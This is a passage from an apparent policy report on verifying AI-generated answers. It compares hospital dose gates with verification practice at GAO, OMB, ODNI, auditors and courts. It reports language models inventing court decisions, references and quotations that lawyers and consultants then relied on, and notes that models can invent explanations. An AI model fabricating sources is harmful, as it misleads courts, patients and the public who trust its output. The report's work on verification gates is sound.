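The laboratory's method transfers best to the numbers in an AI answer, which the hospital's gate already compares with its dosing table. The gate could also compare a recommended dose with the patient's current one, as the laboratory compares a new result with the last. If a patient has been taking 10 mg of methotrexate a week and the assistant recommends 10 mg a day, the weekly total has risen sevenfold. The gate should hold the answer because of that increase, even if someone has entered a cancer diagnosis by mistake, which would let the dose past the dosing table. As with potassium, the hospital would have to set the limit on changes separately for each drug, because doctors adjust some doses often and others almost never.

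The laboratory's low rate for whole tubes suggests that long answers will also rarely clear in full. If software could clear 90% of claims automatically and each answer contained five, it would clear only 59% of answers completely. The hospital should base its pharmacists' hours on the number of whole answers held, or release the verified claims and hold only the rest.

The handling of critical laboratory results is also a useful model. The laboratory holds the number for a specialist to review but warns the clinician at once, so the review doesn't delay the patient's care. A hospital's night-time page to a doctor works the same way. If the doctor phones in a dose, the nurse should read it back.

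Other laboratory methods depend on physical measurements that a language model doesn't have. An analyzer can detect burst blood cells separately from the potassium they release, but a model's stated confidence is not an independent signal of that kind. Control samples are also much less useful for language models. An analyzer that measures a known potassium sample correctly will probably measure the next patient's potassium correctly, because the chemistry is the same. A language model's correct answer to one question is weaker evidence that it will answer the next one correctly, even if the questions are similar.

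Drug alerts have a similar advantage because they work from coded prescriptions. Software can match warfarin and an antibiotic in an order with near certainty, but an AI answer might refer to "her usual blood thinner" or leave out the second drug. A hard stop on free text would therefore miss some dangerous combinations and block harmless discussions of them. Where the hospital does use a hard stop, Strom's trial suggests first asking whether any patient legitimately needs the blocked treatment. Some cancer patients need methotrexate daily, so a hard stop on daily doses needs an override that a pharmacist can grant within minutes, and someone has to check every month for patients whose treatment it delayed.

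Penda's results are the hardest to apply to the hospital's assistant, because Penda's clinicians had examined the patient and made a decision before the AI commented. A nurse who asks the assistant for a dose usually has no answer of her own to compare with its answer. Experts found 4.2% of Penda's red alerts unsafe or inappropriate, but these did little visible harm when clinicians could weigh them against their own judgement. If the same share of the doses nurses were about to give were unsafe or inappropriate, the rate would be almost 17 times the hospital's limit for releasing an answer unchecked.

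## How official reports, intelligence, audits and courts check claims

Unlike laboratories, which mostly check numbers, government auditors, science agencies, intelligence services and courts have to check prose, which is also what an AI assistant produces. Each of these fields had rules for deciding whether a piece of evidence supports a sentence before language models existed. Financial auditors check numbers too, but they have thought hardest about which errors matter.

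| Practice | What triggers the check | Who checks | Evidence required | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Accountability Office reports | Every sentence in a draft | An analyst from outside the team | Sufficient, credible support for the sentence | The team must fix or remove the sentence |
| Federal peer review | Science likely to affect important policies or business decisions | Specialists who did not work on the draft | Sound data, methods and reasoning | The agency may still publish, but it must also publish the criticism |
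| Intelligence analysis | Every analytic product | The analyst's own agency, with periodic reviews by a central office | Described sources, stated assumptions and explained uncertainty | Reviewers use the findings in training and report them to Congress |
| Financial audit | A company's annual accounts | An outside accounting firm | Documents behind a sample of the figures | The company corrects the accounts, or the auditor publicly objects |
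| Court filings | A signature on the document | The signer, then the opponent and the judge | Legal authorities that exist and say what the filing claims | The court may punish the signer afterwards |

### Following one sentence through GAO

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. GAO's *The Rigorous Process for Producing Fact-Based Information* (2019) describes a two-step check. In "indexing", the team that drafted the report links every sentence to its supporting evidence. In "referencing", an analyst who did not work on the report opens each link, evaluates the evidence, and approves or rejects the sentence.

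Suppose a draft says, "The agency inspected 412 of its 1,030 high-hazard dams in 2025, or 40 percent." (The sentence and the agency are invented.)

1. The team links 412 to an extract from the agency's inspection database, 1,030 to its list of dams, and 40 percent to a spreadsheet.
2. The referencer repeats the division and gets the same answer.
3. The referencer opens the extract and sees that it covers October 2024 to September 2025, which is the government's fiscal year. It also lists inspections instead of dams, and inspectors visited 22 dams twice.
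4. The referencer rejects the sentence.
5. The team changes it to "In fiscal year 2025, the agency inspected 390 of its 1,030 high-hazard dams, or 38 percent", and links it to a new count. The referencer checks it again.

Software that only searched the source for the number would have passed the first version, because the extract contained 412 entries. The referencer also has to judge whether the source is credible. If the agency fills in the database itself and nobody has tested the data, the team may need to visit some dams or say that the figure comes from the agency.

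The method puts the burden of proof on the writers, since a sentence without a link fails. But referencing can't catch omissions, such as not mentioning that most of the uninspected dams stand above towns, so other reviews have to find them. According to GAO (2025), supervisors from outside the team and specialists such as economists, nurses and data scientists read the draft, and the audited agency can comment before publication. The agency has a strong reason to point out errors that make it look bad, but much less reason to mention an omission that spares it.

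GAO also tests its checking process by reviewing its own work every year, and about every three years auditors from other countries pick reports at random and examine the records behind them. GAO passed the 2023 external review with the highest rating, which is reasonable evidence that staff follow the procedure. But GAO's two accounts don't include the share of sentences that referencers reject or the number of errors that readers find later.

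### When government science needs outside review

Referencing tests whether the evidence supports a sentence, but specialists have to judge whether that evidence came from a sound study. OMB's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005), first issued in December 2004, specifies when federal agencies must seek peer review before publishing.

The ordinary peer review requirement covers "influential scientific information", meaning information that will have a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private decisions. Reviewers must be experts who took no part in the work, but the agency can choose between getting written reviews from a few of them and convening a full panel.

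A scientific assessment, a document that evaluates a whole body of knowledge, gets a stricter review if it could have an impact of more than $500 million in any year, or if it is novel, controversial, precedent-setting or of significant interest to other agencies. A review of evidence on a chemical would qualify if a ban could cost industry $600 million a year. An assessment that relied on a new way of estimating cancer risk could qualify even without such a cost.

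For these assessments, the agency generally can't use its own scientists as reviewers. It must give reviewers enough background on the key studies and models to understand the analysis, and invite public comment where feasible. It must also publish the reviewers' report and a written response explaining where it agrees or disagrees.

Using either test is better than using money alone, because a large impact raises the harm from an error and a novel method makes an error more likely. The two tests roughly match the two quantities in the hospital's cost rule. The bulletin encourages agencies to weigh costs against benefits and counts delay as a cost.

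The gate requires experts to review an assessment before its release, but officials can still publish it over the reviewers' objections. The bulletin gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. An agency that ignores serious criticism has to do so in public, which may deter it when journalists and opponents are paying attention.

Agencies can skip the review for urgent health and safety information. An agency head can also waive or postpone it for a compelling reason, but a postponed review must take place as soon as practicable. A draft under review must carry a disclaimer that the agency has not formally released it. If the draft is highly relevant to a current policy decision, the disclaimer must appear on every page.

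The bulletin was still in use in 2026. In its September report on scientific standards, the Department of Health and Human Services says it follows the bulletin (HHS, 2026). Congress.wiki's *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025* describes a bill that would make OMB update its wider guidance on information quality, but the bill's last recorded progress was in February 2026.

Agencies decide for themselves whether the first trigger applies. The Labor Department's benefits regulator, EBSA, concluded in its *FY 2025 Report pursuant to the Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* that it produces no influential scientific information. That may well be right for an office that oversees pensions and health plans, but agencies use the same kind of self-assessment to decide which of their AI uses are high-impact. As a counterweight, the bulletin leaves OMB significant authority to decide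 for itself that information is "highly influential", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review*.

### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence

An intelligence analyst often has to make a claim that nobody can yet check, such as a forecast. The reader needs to know how likely the event is and how good the evidence for that estimate is. For example, two people might both put a coin's chance of heads at about 50%, but one who has tossed it 10,000 times can have high confidence in that estimate, while one who has never seen it would have much less.

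The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, keeps these two judgements apart in Directive 203. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), as the directive is titled, gives analysts two sets of words for likelihood:

| Chance | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
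| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

An intelligence analyst's confidence in a judgement depends on the reasoning behind it and on the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts who state a confidence level must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood, so "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is not allowed. They could instead write, "An attack this year is unlikely. Our confidence in this judgement is low because it rests on one source, who lost access in March." A minister reading this knows that finding another source could change the judgement.

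A hospital could likewise report its gate's error rate separately from the size of the sample behind it. But the directive's terms are too coarse for the hospital's decisions. A 1% chance of a wrong dose would count as "remote", although it is four times the hospital's limit for releasing an answer unchecked. The directive also doesn't define "high" or "low" confidence, so two agencies can use the same word for evidence of different quality.

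Directive 203 also warns against too much caution. It says that analysis must arrive in time to be acted on, and that analysts should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong. A designer who counts only the false claims a gate lets through has no similar safeguard against excessive caution.

Enforcement is weaker than at GAO. Agencies must review their products against the standards, and ODNI runs its own periodic reviews, but the directive doesn't require anyone to approve each product before release, so these reviews are closer to monitoring than to a gate. An analyst who believes that politics has distorted a judgement can complain in confidence to an independent ombuds within ODNI, usually after trying their own agency. The directive appears to remain in force, since the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) marks withdrawn directives in its list and had not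 marked 203 as of July 2026.

### Small errors that matter in an audit

Financial auditors can't examine every payment a large company makes, so they decide in advance how large an error must be to matter. An error is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Auditors often start with a threshold of about 5% of annual profit before tax, then examine the largest and riskiest items and a sample of the rest. They compare the accounts with invoices, contracts and confirmations from banks. If they find a material error and the company refuses to correct it, they say so in their published opinion.

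A percentage is only a starting point, because a small error can hide something important. The US Securities and Exchange Commission warned accountants about this in its 1999 Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99. Suppose a company reports a profit of $10.02 million, and its bank can demand repayment of a loan if profit falls below $10 million. An auditor finds that the company overstated its profit by $40,000. The error is only 0.4%, far below the usual starting point, but the true profit is $9.98 million, which breaks the terms of the loan.

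The Commission's other examples include an error that turns a loss into a profit, one that raises managers' bonuses, and one that conceals an illegal payment. A $5,000 bribe recorded as a consulting fee barely changes the accounts, but it shows investors that managers broke the law and falsified a record.

A false reference in a report can be material even if the sentence it supports is true and of little importance. Readers take a reference to mean that somebody consulted the source. If the source doesn't exist, nobody can have read it, and that casts doubt on every other reference the same people prepared.

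### Fabricated citations in court

In June 2023, a federal judge in New York sanctioned lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for relying on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes what happened to one of the fake decisions, which the judge attached to the ruling as an example, with a watermark saying not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal databases, at first loaded its full text and added links to its citations. Within days they replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers. Other courts have since cited *Mata* more than 260 times, but only one has cited the fake decision, in a ruling about the danger of such cases. The warning probably worked better because the databases also removed the links.

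Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of rulings on AI fabrications. It mainly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on fabricated material, and it excludes mere accusations by an opponent. In December 2025 it held 712 decisions, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 the total was 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

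The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools, and thinks there aren't that many cases overall. The recent figures may still rise, because cases can take months to enter the database. It now has 944 cases from earlier years (the total minus the 2026 cases), over 200 more than it held in late December 2025.

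The database also omits fabrications that nobody caught, as UNC Law Library points out. The remaining errors may be harder to catch. A federal appeals court said in February that the problem often involves false quotes or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains that a database search won't reveal that a real case has been cited for a point it doesn't support. In the study of Colombian law described earlier, such citations outnumbered invented ones by nearly 30 to one. A fall in invented cases is therefore weak evidence that filings have become accurate.

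Courts decide sanctions case by case. In the rulings Charlotin lists from late April and early May 2026, people without lawyers mostly received warnings. Lawyers ordered to pay owed between $1,000 and $17,200, and some courts also struck briefs, ordered training or referred the lawyer to the bar. A New York judge ended a case by ruling against a lawyer's side and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the attorneys who uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

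Almost every time, the person who signed the filing had not opened the cited cases and compared them with the argument. A second lawyer's signature doesn't help if that lawyer has no time to check the citations. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which the local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules but sanctioned only the other two.

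Corrections need checking too. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes an appeal in which the opposing lawyer found six invented cases in a brief. The lawyer who had filed it called them citation or formatting errors, then filed more invented cases, for a total of 23. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who "corrected" false quotations by deleting the quotation marks and leaving the inaccurate descriptions in place. That lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees.

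Some errors also get past the judge. Charlotin links both the prosecutor and the trial judge in a Georgia murder case, *Payne v. State*, to fabricated and misrepresented authorities. The state's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that didn't exist.

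### Would a new certificate help?

Some courts ordered people to disclose their use of AI or certify that they had checked its output. Florida replaced its local versions of these orders with a single rule on 28 May 2026. Under the Florida Supreme Court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), anyone who signs a filing represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", whether or not they used AI. Walter's *Rules Round-Up* lists reprimand, contempt and striking the document among the possible sanctions.

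AI obligations differed from one local court to the next in Florida. The Florida Supreme Court (2026) said in an administrative order that a uniform approach would better balance its own needs with those of people who file documents. According to Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026), the order overrides the local AI requirements.

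Critics of such rules argue that existing duties suffice. *A Positive Step* (Langham, 2026) notes that signers in Florida already represented that they had read the document, had good grounds for it and were not filing it to cause delay. The federal courts' Rule 11 likewise requires a reasonable inquiry before filing, and the judge in *Mata* punished the lawyers without an AI rule. A new certificate may also go unread by people who don't read the cases they cite.

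This argument is convincing for lawyers but weaker for people who represent themselves. They account for about 60% of the 1,058 US cases that UNC Law Library counted in Charlotin's data in June, and many of them may not know that a chatbot can invent a court decision. LawNext's *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations With New Rule* (2026) reports that the new duty covers them as well as lawyers. A plain sentence beside the signature could prevent some honest mistakes, though nobody has yet shown that it does.

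Under both the old duties and the new certificate, the court accepts a filing first, and the opponent and the judge then spend their time finding the errors. With a true gate, the court would look up every citation when someone submits a filing and ask the filer to fix any it can't find. It should still record the original filing time, because a wrongly flagged citation could otherwise make someone miss a deadline and lose the case. To catch citations to real cases that don't support the argument, the court could borrow GAO's method and require a link to the exact passage behind each legal claim.

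### Two official reports with false references

In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the computer system that the Australian government uses to penalize welfare recipients who miss obligations such as appointments. Its contract with the government was worth about A$440,000. After the government published the report, Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to academic works that didn't exist and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, disclosed that its team had used a language model from OpenAI, and repaid the last instalment of its fee.

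Nobody with the job of rejecting unsupported sentences seems to have opened the references, at Deloitte before delivery or at the department before publication. A referencer would have found the invented works within minutes, because there were no sources to link to. The department said that the corrections didn't change the report's substance or recommendations. That may be true, but an auditor would also ask what the false references concealed, since they gave the impression that someone had read the research and the court judgment, which was part of what the government was paying for.

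In the US, a presidential commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published *The MAHA Report* on chronic disease in children on 22 May 2025. A week later, the news site NOTUS reported that at least seven of its cited sources didn't appear to exist. One was a paper on adolescent anxiety attributed to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who said she hadn't written it. Other researchers said the report misdescribed papers they had written. The White House blamed formatting problems and replaced the references. Some of the original links contained a marker that OpenAI's tools add to citations, which strongly suggests that someone used AI, though the White House did not say how.

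Someone should have looked up each reference and compared the real papers with the claims about them, but these checks were missing or failed. The commission also published no outside peer review with the report. OMB's strictest review seems intended for controversial assessments of large bodies of health research like this one, but the bulletin covers agencies, and it's debatable whether it binds a commission that advises the president. Peer review would probably have caught some of the misdescribed findings. It would be less reliable at catching invented references, because reviewers under the bulletin are asked to judge methods and reasoning and don't have to look up every citation.

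The day after the report came out, President Trump signed an executive order on scientific standards. According to HHS, its principles include transparency, unbiased peer review and skepticism about findings. These are good principles, but they would not have stopped this report unless someone had been required to apply them to each reference before publication.

### When writing takes minutes and checking takes hours

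Referencing used to limit output less than writing did, because a team might spend months gathering evidence for a report and only another week or two checking the draft. A language model can draft the same number of pages in minutes. If a draft contains 900 claims and a referencer needs four minutes for each, checking it takes 60 hours, during which the model could write hundreds more drafts.

An organization can reduce those hours without giving up the check. Software can first confirm that every reference exists, every quotation appears in its source, and the numbers match. The referencer can then prioritize claims by materiality. If 150 of the 900 claims support the report's conclusions or could seriously harm someone, checking all of those takes ten hours. Checking a random tenth of the other 750 takes five more.

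The sample can show that a report is unreliable, but correcting the errors in the sample doesn't fix the rest of the report. If 2% of the 750 minor claims are wrong, there are 15 errors, and a sample of 75 has about an 80% chance of including at least one. Correcting only the errors in the sample would leave 13 or 14. If the sample fails, the whole draft should therefore go back to the people who produced it. The draft should also go back if it contains a single invented reference, however minor the sentence it supports.

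If referencing takes 15 hours a report, an organization with 60 hours a week for it can publish four reports a week, no matter how many a model can write. The rest have to wait, or go out as drafts with a disclaimer on every page like the one OMB requires. Urgent health findings could go out sooner under a rule like the bulletin's, with a date set for the postponed check.

The producer should also supply the links, as GAO's teams do. This shifts much of the work from the opponent, the client or the public to whoever saved time by using AI. But a model can generate links as quickly as prose, and in the test of clinical answers described earlier, real quotations often only partly supported the claims. AI can also help with the review, and HHS reports that its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is developing AI tools to check the scientific quality of documents before they are cleared.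 Such tools could catch many mistakes early, but they are weak checks, and a person still has to judge whether a passage supports an important claim.

In GAO's process, the referencer can question the analysts who did the work, which is hard to reproduce when a model writes the draft. If the referencer asks why the draft counts a dam as inspected, an analyst can explain what the audited agency's staff said and produce the notes. A model has interviewed no one, and it can invent explanations as easily as it invents references. The organization should therefore assign each important section to a person who has read the sources and can answer the referencer's questions, and should withhold any section that nobody can explain.
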